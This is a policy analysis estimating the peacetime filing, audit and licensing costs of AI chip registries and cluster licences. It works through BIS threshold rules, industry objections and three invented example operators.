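# The peacetime costs of chip registries and licences for AI clusters

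## What the proposals require and which costs to count

Chip registries and cluster licences are proposed ways to track the hardware behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under a registry, a government would record which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Under a licence, a company would need permission before it built or ran a large installation of those chips. Supporters want such schemes in place before a crisis, so that governments could later enforce rules on AI development, including a halt. The peacetime cost of the schemes depends on their design and on which costs are counted.

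An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operation, so the H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. Another chip's score divided by 15,824 is its size in "H100-equivalents". A cluster is a set of accelerators networked to work on one job. Most proposals target clusters because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a few (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

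### Why keep records before a crisis

One motive for tracking chips, separate from any future halt, is to enforce existing export controls. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and enforcement depends on knowing where a chip ends up after its first sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls provide no means of finding out. In November 2026 the Commerce Department widened the restrictions further, limiting chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requiring licences for five more countries, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker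 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The other motive is to keep a later limit possible. Barnett argues that governments may one day decide to restrain AI development, and that they can do so only if they can find the chips. Barnett considers this fairly easy for now, because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make the chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading the hardware, and chips already sold are much harder to trace than chips leaving a factory. Nobody knows how much spread would be too much, so Barnett advises starting early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for building a "pause button" before it is needed.

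Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a September bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prison terms and a "corporate death penalty" for violators but no chip registry or cluster licence. This leaves open how the department would find a cluster if its owner did not report it.

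Barnett says early action has "relatively small costs today" but gives no figure. The claim may well be right for some designs and wrong for others.

### Six designs, from lightest to heaviest

| Design | Who files | When | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor sales records | The few companies that sell AI chips | At manufacture and first sale | A national agency |
| Cluster notice | Anyone who owns or plans a cluster above the threshold | On crossing the threshold, then at set intervals | A national agency |
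| Transfer registry | Makers, sellers and resellers | Each time a chip changes hands | A national or international registry |
| Registry with location checks | The same firms, plus whoever houses the chips | At each transfer and each check | The registry and its inspectors or timing servers |
| Cluster licence | The would-be operator | Before building or running the cluster | A licensing authority, which must reply |
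| On-chip licence | The chip's operator | Each time the digital key runs out | The authority that issues keys |

The lightest design depends on only a few companies selling the hardware. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng (2024) proposed that vendors register high-end chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Nvidia and AMD then held more than 95 percent of the market, so two or three companies would do all the filing. Most other chip designers at the time rented out access to their chips through the cloud instead of selling them, and a sales record would miss those chips.

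Cluster notices move the reporting duty from the seller to the owner. The fullest version is in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a response to a BIS proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers and owners of large clusters. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, wanted a registry of every US cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second (OP/s), which is the 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s. Data centres would report their chip models, chip numbers and total computing power, update the figures regularly and give prompt notice of large purchases. The institute had doubts about the threshold, because a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, large enough to trigger the government's reporting duties, in about 11 days. With a threshold of 10^19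 OP/s, the smallest registered cluster would need roughly a quarter of a year for the same run.

Real proposals usually span more than one row of the table. The institute also asked chip-makers to report large purchases and the buyer's identity, and cluster owners to report when they resell chips. That comes close to a transfer registry, which tracks each chip as it changes hands. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers log every transfer from factory to destruction, and suggests that the scheme could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a cryptographic identifier and recording its serial number, past owners, declared use and every move between organisations or across borders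 in a central database. They concede that the system would have to be automatic, because factories make millions of portable chips a year.

Convergence Analysis also wanted transfer reports but expected difficulty in extending them abroad. The US would have to broaden the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US controls to some goods made in other countries, and allies would probably object to the surveillance.

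Location checks can help catch errors and fraud in a registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two methods. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and leave cameras behind, which requires no new technology but does require the owner to let them in. Alternatively, the chip can answer a coded message from several servers whose positions are known, and the delay in its replies shows roughly where it is. The second method may reveal only a general location, but anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake the answer. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a cluster fit for the largest training runs needs so many chips that a diversion on that scale would be hard to hide.

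A cluster licence, unlike a registry, requires the government's approval. Belfield's proposal comes closest to this. Governments would let a company accumulate a very large stock of advanced chips only if it complied with their rules on notice, security and testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a far lower threshold. Its draft treaty would allow clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only inside monitored facilities. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead require approval to develop and release AI models, whatever hardware a firm owns.

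With an on-chip licence, the chip itself enforces the permission to run. In the version from Al Ramiah and colleagues, each key allows a fixed amount of computation or time, after which the operator must obtain a new one. Keys can arrive on physical media, so the method also works for machines with no internet connection. Renewal could be automatic in normal times and stop in an emergency. Ansari describes a variant in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its performance. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that a firmware version could be ready within a year, though a determined owner could tamper with it. Ansari says hardware versions still need research and development.

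### The kinds of cost

The most visible cost is filing work, the hours a firm's staff spend reading the rule, counting chips, submitting forms and answering questions about them. The agency also spends money on the officials, software and inspectors needed to turn filings into a usable record. Operators lose money too when they must wait for a decision before using finished hardware or developing a planned site. This delay can cost far more than the paperwork, because an idle cluster loses value every day.

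The remaining effects are harder to put in dollars. Exposure of secrets is the harm a business suffers if rivals, thieves or foreign governments learn from its filings how much computing power it has and where. Effects on competition arise when a duty burdens small firms more than large ones or shuts them out of a market. Barnett, for example, recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering them towards rented cloud capacity, which would narrow their choices even if they never filed anything. Effects on national position are the gains or losses of a country's AI industry against its foreign rivals, including any business that moves abroad to escape the rule.

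A cost estimate should list one-off and yearly costs separately. If the first inventory costs F and updates cost Y a year, the total over n years is F + nY before discounting. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm spends 100 hours on the first inventory and 20 hours a year on updates. At $100 an hour, it pays $10,000 once and $2,000 a year, or $20,000 over five years. Comparing one design's launch year with another's ordinary year would make the first look five or six times as expensive, even if the two designs cost the same. If Barnett is right that chips become harder to trace once they have spread, the first inventory will cost more each year a government waits.

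A second distinction is between the cost of being registered and the cost of being refused. Convergence Analysis expected a registry to have minimal effects on innovation because it restricts nobody, but that reasoning covers only refusals. Every registered firm spends hours filing and has secrets exposed, even if it is never refused anything. Cluster licences and on-chip licences add the peacetime costs of refusals and of delays for applicants who are eventually approved.

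The cost of a halt is separate from the cost of a registry. If a government ordered every large cluster to stop, the losses would be enormous, but they would come from the order, whichever record the government used to enforce it. A critic can fairly reply that a registry makes such orders more likely, and Convergence Analysis agrees that a registry would make restrictive policies more feasible. But pricing that effect would require estimates of the probability of a halt, the damage it would do and the harm it would prevent. The result would be an assessment of halts, and a budget office could learn little from it about the registry.

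### The baseline

A scheme's cost should include only what it adds to the record-keeping that firms and agencies already do. Cloud firms already keep detailed records. According to Ansari, they track accelerator types, hours of use, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for billing, service optimisation and fraud detection. If a notice requires a cloud firm to report the number of H100s in a building, the only added cost is the staff time to extract, check and sign the figure, because the inventory system already exists. But each provider's records don't cover hardware that a company or university runs for itself. Such an owner probably has invoices and an asset list, which may not show which chips share a network.

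The baseline excludes proposed laws until they pass. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) covers a bill that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. For now, the cost of a cluster notice includes answering every question on it. If Congress enacted the bill, owners of very large clusters would already be describing their sites to the agency, and the notice's cost should then include only the questions that the environmental form left out.

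The same rule applies to government, so the time existing staff spend on a registry should be counted as a cost. If an official moves from smuggling cases to registry forms, the public still pays that official's salary, and work on the smuggling cases is delayed. Convergence Analysis called BIS "severely underfunded" in 2024 and noted that the president generally cannot increase its funding without Congress.

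### Three example operators

Average costs hide most of the important differences between operators, so this section uses three invented examples. A is a developer with 100,000 H100-class chips, B is a cloud firm with 2,000, and C is a university laboratory with 64. C is tiny by commercial standards, but it has four times as many chips as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

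| Operator | Chips | Speed at 16 bits (OP/s) | Hardware at $40,000 a chip | Staff hours that cost 1% of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | 100,000 | 9.9 × 10^19 | $4 billion | 400,000 |
| B, cloud firm | 2,000 | 2.0 × 10^18 | $80 million | 8,000 |
| C, university laboratory | 64 | 6.3 × 10^16 | $2.56 million | 256 |

Both prices behind the table are assumptions. The $40,000 is for an installed chip, including its share of the server, the network and the building work. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, which leaves $8,750 per chip for everything else. That allowance is a guess, and the chip price may have changed since. At $31,250 with no allowance, A's hardware would be worth $3.1 billion, B's $62.5 million and C's $2 million. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimated loss from delay, which grows with the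 value of the idle hardware, but would not change the estimated cost of filing work.

The $100 hourly rate covers wages and overheads. An outside lawyer would cost more and a laboratory technician less, and a form that needs a lawyer could easily cost several times the estimate. An error in the hourly rate, unlike an error in the chip price, changes the filing bill proportionally. At $200 an hour, every filing estimate doubles.

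## Estimating the filing work: who is covered and for how many hours

A scheme's filing bill comes from a short formula:

yearly cost = firms covered × filings per firm × hours per filing × hourly cost

If 15 firms each file four times a year and spend 83 hours on each filing, at $100 an hour, the combined cost is about $500,000 a year. Set-up adds a one-time cost in the first year. These are roughly the official figures for the cluster notice that BIS proposed in 2024. Industry groups criticized the hours estimate, but the number of firms can change the total much more, and that number depends on how the threshold is worded.

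### Turning a threshold into chips

The BIS proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second "for AI training, without sparsity". Sparsity lets a chip skip zeros, so its maker can advertise a higher speed. The proposal did not specify a precision, meaning the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the threshold is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 50,500 at 8-bit precision.

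Operator A, with 100,000 chips, is about 1,100 chips below the 16-bit threshold but has nearly twice the 8-bit threshold. Its lawyers could defend using either one. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports the faster 8-bit speed, but "for AI training" supports the 16-bit speed if A trains its models in 16 bits. BIS did settle one similar question by stating that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is also how chip-makers count. If BIS had counted the pair as one, the 16-bit threshold would have been about 202,000 H100s.

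The chips must also share a fast network. The 2023 executive order behind the proposal set the minimum link speed at 100 gigabits a second, and BIS proposed 300. Suppose A ran two separate clusters of 50,000 chips. Each would reach 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 8 bits, just under the threshold, so A would have no cluster to report on either reading. If fast links joined the two clusters, A would have to report, because BIS treated machines that connect through other machines as one cluster.

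A threshold in TPP largely avoids the argument over precision, because TPP adjusts for the number of bits. A limit of 12 million TPP, for example, equals about 760 H100s. B's fleet totals 31.6 million TPP and C's about 1 million. In its January 2025 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the same unit to let one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, under a lighter procedure.

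| Threshold | H100s needed | A (100,000) | B (2,000) | C (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits | 101,000 | No | No | No |
| 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits | 50,500 | Files | No | No |
| 10^19 OP/s at 16 bits | 10,100 | Files | No | No |
| 12 million TPP | 760 | Files | Files | No |
| 1 megawatt | 700 to 1,400 | Files | Files | No |
| Above 16 H100-equivalents | 17 | Files | Files | Files |

The megawatt row has a range because chips account for only part of a data centre's power. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) lists both the H100 and its successor, the H200, at 700 watts. One megawatt would therefore run about 1,430 chips if nothing else drew power, or about 710 assuming servers and cooling double the draw. In either case, B must file and C, at 90 kilowatts or less, does not have to.

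An outsider can check power more easily than chip counts, but a limit based on power alone would also cover data centres that do no AI work. As chips become more efficient, an operator may also fall below a power limit while doing the same computing, whereas a fixed limit on computing speed would cover more operators as chips improve.

In April 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, proposed registering large computing sites. According to the Compute Law Blog, a site would qualify if it could draw at least 20 megawatts, connected at 60 kilovolts or more and hosted at least 1 megawatt of computing. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 20 megawatts is about 14,000 H100s, so B would fall outside the proposed rule even though it passes the 1-megawatt test.

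*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) proposes adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, to the thresholds for clusters. It points out that all such thresholds so far measure only speed, which favours older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s, for example, are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so they can run much larger models. Under the proposed limit, an owner of 80-gigabyte A100s would have to file from the 17th chip instead of roughly the 51st. This would close a gap in the draft treaty's threshold, but most of the new filers would be small operators with old equipment.

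### Counting the firms

Counting the operators above the threshold is fairly easy at the top of the market, because few companies can spend $4 billion on one cluster. BIS put the number at between zero and 15 companies, all large technology firms. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which discusses the same threshold as it stood in the executive order, accepts that it would miss some clusters able to train leading models. The paper still expects the threshold to give the government a view of the most important hardware, and says that covering few firms eases most worries about the burden.

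Public data are thin at lower thresholds. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only about 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, so if an analyst found 40 eligible clusters in it, the true number might be between 200 and 400. That estimate is rough because coverage is uneven. The dataset includes 43 percent of Meta's computing power, 10 percent of the computing power of Amazon's cloud business and none of Apple's. It also includes a matching machine for about half of the largest known training runs, so multiplying by five or ten would probably overstate the number of very large clusters.

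One cluster can also produce two filings. BIS wanted a report from whoever owned a large cluster and another from whoever ran a training job of more than 10^26 operations. If a developer rents a cloud firm's cluster for such a job, both companies would file, so a count of clusters alone would miss the developer's filing.

Some operators would spend time finding out that they don't need to file. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster with 880 Nvidia processors from four generations. If all 880 were H100s, they would total 13.9 million TPP and exceed a limit of 12 million. Because the fleet is mixed, the university would have to look up each model's score and add up the total. If the rule used BIS's network test, the university could skip this calculation, because its main network runs at only 100 gigabits a second. A well-chosen exemption like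 this saves work for operators who would never have appeared in the registry, a group that official estimates tend to overlook.

The same cluster shows why a form should ask for rated speeds rather than measured use. The researchers had to leave some processors out of their study because their monitoring tools did not work reliably with every generation. If a rule required measurements, every owner with several generations of processor would face the same problem, whereas rated speeds are on the maker's data sheet.

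### Why a fixed threshold reaches more firms each year

If the threshold stays at 10^20 operations a second, fewer chips will be needed to reach it as chips get faster. AMD's MI300X performs 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so about 76,500 of them would reach the threshold, compared with 101,000 H100s. About 40,000 chips would be enough if each were 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

The cost of a cluster that meets the threshold also falls over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At $40,000 per H100, a cluster at the 16-bit threshold costs about $4 billion. At that rate of progress, it would cost $1.1 billion after five years. Operator B, with an $80 million budget, could not afford one for about 15 years, so cheaper chips alone would bring large firms under the rules long before small ones.

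Firms also buy more chips. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A company with 12,600 H100s that expanded at that pace would cross the 16-bit threshold in 18 months. Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, so clusters have probably grown more slowly.

BIS expected the number of covered firms to rise and said it would update the threshold. Raising it could hold the number down, but the registry's purpose may call for lowering it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 101,000 H100s would have to fall to about 11,000 in two years to keep covering equally capable models.

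They also worry about training spread over several sites. A job that needs 100,000 H100s could run on 20 clusters of 5,000, and a government worried about concealment would have to register all of them. For that reason they think the 2023 order's threshold probably needs lowering. They also give the counter-argument that whoever has the most computing power will tend to have the most capable models. If a government cares only about the leaders, it can raise the threshold as the industry grows and keep the list short.

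A budget should state how it assumes the threshold will change. If the threshold rises each year, the total filing cost might stay at the level for 15 firms indefinitely. A threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability could bring in hundreds of firms within a few years.

### The 2024 proposal and its 5,000 hours

BIS proposed its rule on 11 September 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A US company, organisation or individual would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was building or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, running a very large training job, or planning to do either within six months.

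BIS would reply to the email with questions, and the firm would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A firm with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

BIS estimated that the filing work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It did not break the total down by firm or task, or estimate set-up time separately. Critics divided the total by 15 firms and got 333 hours per firm each year, which is about 83 hours a quarter, or about eight weeks of one person's time over the year.

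BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours in total implies an average of at least 333 hours per company, because 15 companies was the top of its range. If only five companies had to file, the average would be 1,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) misread 333 hours as the most that BIS expected of any company.

Much of the work had little to do with hardware, because the questions had to cover how a company trained its models and protected them from theft, who held the finished model files and how the models had performed in safety tests. For clusters, the executive order required companies to report their existence, location and total computing power. A cloud firm with an up-to-date inventory could supply those in far less than 333 hours. Using the BIS figure to estimate the cost of a simple cluster notice would therefore include a good deal of work that the notice would not require.

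### Industry's objections

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology and telecommunications companies, told BIS that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. It asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year and to allow 60 days to answer questions. The Chamber surveyed its members, who also thought the estimate was too low, and asked BIS to require reports annually.

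Their best evidence is the Chamber's list of who would be involved: the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models and test them for safety; the business staff who forecast customers' demand; and the lawyers for each group. If 20 people each spend four hours on a quarterly report, the total is 80 hours, almost the whole quarterly allowance, not counting time spent answering follow-up questions.

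Still, neither group gave its own estimate, and both represent companies that would have had to file. Their comments are good evidence that the full BIS questionnaire would take more than 333 hours. But most of the teams on the Chamber's list would be answering questions about models, so the comments are weak evidence of how long a form covering only chip locations would take.

Switching from quarterly to annual filing would cut the hours by less than three-quarters. Some tasks, such as finding the right people and getting a signature, would be done once a year instead of four times. Other work depends on how much has changed, and a company that bought three batches of chips during the year must describe all three however often it files. Suppose each kind of work takes half of the 83 hours for a quarterly report. Four quarterly reports would take 332 hours, while one annual report would take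 about 208, with 42 for the recurring tasks and 166 for the changes. Annual filing would then save 37 percent of the hours, but the government's record could be up to a year out of date.

Clearer wording might save as much time. BIS said that a company with no changes could send a simple notice saying so, but CCIA found the draft unclear about a cluster that the owner had already reported and was still running, and the Chamber asked the same question. If a one-line confirmation is enough, three of the four reports could take an hour each in a year with no changes. CCIA also wanted standard guidance on measuring computing power, and with it operator A would not have had to argue about precision.

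### What is in force now

The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. There is limited evidence for Ansari's argument that the order nonetheless showed that governments can run reporting based on computing power. BIS carried out a mandatory survey in January 2024 of companies it had identified as developing large models, but the quarterly system seems never to have started. There is no record of the hours spent in a normal year to compare with the estimate of 5,000.

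No general federal duty to report an AI cluster inside the United States appears to be in force in December 2026. The closest current duty comes from an export rule that took effect in November. It lets sellers ship advanced chips without a licence to US-headquartered companies in five countries if they report the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). These reports could supply some entries for a registry, but they don't cover chips that stay in the United States.

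Other federal plans overlap with a cluster notice but don't replace it. In April the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was moving towards its first compulsory national survey of data centres' energy use, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that operators have been able to choose what they disclose because there were no standard federal or state rules on reporting energy use. A compulsory survey would give the government data centres' locations and power figures, from which it could guess how many chips they hold.

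NERC's grid registration might require more of sites. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* describes a working group that wanted registered sites to coordinate with grid operators in real time, follow their instructions and train staff to do both. A cluster notice would add little work for a site that had to meet those demands.

A package of bills from Senator Warner would require federal oversight of leading models and the data centres behind them. One bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The existing federal framework for such access is voluntary.

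### Official estimates for export forms

Export rules contain a second set of official estimates, far smaller than the first. US agencies must estimate the burden of every form they require the public to fill out, and BIS publishes its estimates in its rules.

| Rule | Licence application | Extra filings expected | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, chips and AI models | 29.6 minutes | 800 | 1.5 hours to use a licence exception |
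| January 2026, chips for China and Macau | 29.7 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes to use a licence exception |
| November 2026, affiliates of listed firms | 29.7 minutes | None | 15 hours to ask for removal from a list |

In the January 2025 rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, 800 applications at 29.6 minutes each come to about 395 hours, or $39,500 at $100 an hour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule last month.

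The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), made some sales of H200-class chips to China possible. BIS expected 100 more applications a year and put the extra burden at 28.3 hours. At 29.7 minutes each, 100 applications would take 49.5 hours, and the rule does not explain the difference. The estimates for licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without a licence, also differ between the two rules. BIS allowed 1.5 hours for the paperwork in 2025 and five minutes in 2026, under the same form number. These amounts are too small to matter much to anyone's budget, but the discrepancies suggest that nobody is timing the work carefully.

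The estimates are low because they are for a general-purpose licence application that BIS uses for many kinds of goods. The half-hour appears to cover completing and sending the form. When a new rule requires more evidence, the estimate per form stays the same and only the expected number of forms changes.

The January 2026 rule requires an applicant to show that US customers will not face delays, that the factories making the chips will not divert capacity from US orders, and that shipments to China and Macau will stay below half of US sales. The applicant must also name remote users in certain countries and describe how the buyer screens customers and secures the site. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. All this would take longer than the half hour needed for the form alone. If the evidence took 40 hours to assemble, 100 applications would need 4,000 hours,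 around 80 times what the forms alone require, and the laboratory's fees would be extra.

In principle, the official figure should include most of this. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires the estimates, defines burden to include reading the instructions and searching for the data as well as filling in the form. An analyst who copies 29.7 minutes into a budget for cluster licences is therefore using a number that falls short of the Act's definition.

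The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that a company needs 15 hours to file a request to be removed from the government's list of restricted firms. The document does not concern chip registries, but the company has to make a case and support it, as an applicant for a cluster licence would. Fifteen hours is therefore a better starting point than half an hour, though it is still likely to be low for a contested application.

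### A test against company ownership records

The United States recently tried a much larger registry. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, who owned or controlled them. In its 2022 rule, FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file in the first year. It estimated that a first report would take 90 minutes for a company with simple ownership and nearly 11 hours for one with complex ownership, including time to understand the rule and collect the information.

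FinCEN estimated that naming the owners of a simple company would take three times as long as BIS estimates for an application to export AI chips. It put the cost at about $85 to $2,600 per company and the first-year total at roughly $22.7 billion. The average was only about $700 per company, but the total was large because the requirement covered so many companies.

Companies' actual spending is harder to establish. Court rulings suspended and revived the duty to file around the main deadline at the start of 2025. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, which had made up nearly all of the expected filers. The exemption removed the need for most of the later updates in the forecast, but companies that had already filed could not recover the hours or the legal fees.

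The formula works reasonably well in this case if the hours include preparation. Its main weakness was assuming that the rule would last. The firm in the earlier example, which spends $10,000 on set-up and $2,000 a year on updates, would pay an average of $4,000 a year over five years. If the government dropped the scheme after one year, the firm would have paid $12,000 for a single year of records. A scheme with high set-up costs is unlikely to be worthwhile unless it has enough political support to survive a change of government.

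FinCEN expected about two million times as many filers for its ownership registry as a cluster notice would have at the 2024 threshold. Even at 3,330 hours each, ten times the BIS average, 15 firms would together spend $5 million a year. Filing costs would approach those of the ownership registry only if the threshold were low enough to cover ordinary computers.

### The sum for A, B and C

The table estimates each example operator's filing cost at $100 an hour, first using the BIS average of 333 hours a year and then ten times that. The higher figure, 3,330 hours, is the work of one and a half to two full-time staff. Nobody in the 2024 debate proposed it, but it is included to show how much the cost depends on the hours.

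| Operator | Yearly cost at 333 hours | Share of hardware value | Yearly cost at 3,330 hours | Share of hardware value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, $4 billion | $33,300 | 0.0008% | $333,000 | 0.008% |
| B, $80 million | $33,300 | 0.04% | $333,000 | 0.4% |
| C, $2.56 million | $33,300 | 1.3% | $333,000 | 13% |

For A, industry's complaint about the hours hardly affects the case for or against a registry, because even at the higher figure A would pay about as much each year as it paid for eight of its 100,000 chips. B would notice $333,000 but could probably absorb it. C could not reasonably spend 13 percent of its hardware's value on forms every year, which is one reason the burden on small operators needs separate treatment.

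These figures exclude set-up costs, which BIS did not estimate. If set-up costs as much as one year's filing, each operator would pay a total of about $200,000 over five years at the lower rate and $2 million at the higher one. The higher total is 2.5 percent of B's hardware cost. Set-up could cost more if the scheme needed new inventory software, though cloud firms like B already have most of the records.

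The table almost certainly overstates the cost of a plain cluster notice for B and C, because most of BIS's questions were about training leading models, and B and C would have little to report on that. If C spent 20 hours a year on filing after set-up, as in the earlier illustration, its yearly cost would be less than 0.1 percent of its hardware's value. A government that set a very low threshold could keep the cost tolerable by giving small owners a short form.

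National totals are more sensitive to how many firms are covered. If a lower threshold brought in 1,500 firms, together they would spend about $50 million a year at 333 hours each, $500 million at ten times as many hours, and $3 million at the short form's 20 hours. The number of firms is invented because nobody has a reliable count, but the totals show that a low threshold and a long questionnaire are expensive mainly in combination.

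The number of filings in a transfer registry depends on what counts as one transfer. At half an hour per report, if B bought its 2,000 chips in one order and the seller could report the order as a batch, the filing would cost $50. If the rule required a report for each eight-chip server, the 250 reports would take 125 hours and cost $12,500. One report per chip would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000. For A's 100,000 chips, the same three options would cost $50, $625,000 and $5 million. A batch report would need a list of serial numbers, which takes some time to prepare, but the seller's systems should be able to produce it automatically.

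## Pricing location checks and on-chip licences

A registry goes out of date whenever an owner moves, sells or scraps a chip without reporting it. To keep the record accurate, a government can have someone count the chips, have a company sign for them, or time a signal from each one to check its location. It could also require on-chip licences, which make a chip stop or slow down unless its owner holds a current key. Nobody has published a cost per chip for any of these measures, so an estimate has to start from the work involved.

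### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest Congress has come to requiring location checks. The fullest public text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga submitted for the annual defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that every exported advanced data-centre chip have a way to confirm that nobody has diverted it to a country under US arms embargo or another country Commerce names. Audits, attestations and timed signals would all qualify, and Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a chip registry for US exports.

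The Act places no requirements on chips inside the United States, so A, B and C would pay nothing for clusters there. But checking a chip takes much the same work anywhere, so the Act's costs are a useful guide to those of a domestic scheme.

The Act will probably become law soon. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add this and two other chip-export bills to the defence bill, and that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But the leaders had not yet released the final wording, which could differ from the June text.

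Under that text, Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on possible checks and what they might cost. If the bill became law at the end of December, the report would be due around the end of July 2027. It could contain the first official estimate of the cost per chip.

### On-site audits

In an audit, inspectors visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers they find with the registry. They can check a random sample if a full count would take too long. Operator A's 100,000 chips fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, and counting them all at two minutes per server would take 417 hours. If 1 percent of the servers were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing server with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, and would take ten hours to check. Inspectors could count all of B's 250 servers in about eight hours and C's eight servers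 in about a quarter of an hour.

Most of the cost therefore comes from travelling to the site. Suppose two inspectors each spend three days on a visit, including travel. At $100 an hour their time costs $4,800, and fares and hotels might bring the total to $8,000. If A or B spends 30 hours preparing records and escorting the inspectors, the visit costs $11,000. C might need ten hours, for a total of $9,000. Almost all of this cost recurs, because each visit requires the same travel and escorts. An operator with five sites would need five visits.

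Under the Act, exporters would have to arrange the checks and would probably pay for them at first, though they could pass the cost on to customers. A domestic registry might send government inspectors instead, in which case the owner would pay only for its staff's time. The Act calls for "periodic" audits without saying how often. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, argues that visits should come at random or at very short notice. That would cost owners somewhat more, because they would have to keep records and escorts ready all year.

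Nvidia already does some of this checking by inspecting customers' sites after shipping chips to them, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). If an existing visit would satisfy the new rule, its cost belongs in the baseline.

### Signed attestations

An attestation is a signed statement that a company can account for all its chips. Signing one is cheap. If each statement takes 20 hours of record-checking and legal review, plus an hour for every 1,000 chips, A would spend 120 hours, or $12,000, while B would spend $2,200 and C about $2,000. Quarterly statements would cost up to four times as much as annual ones.

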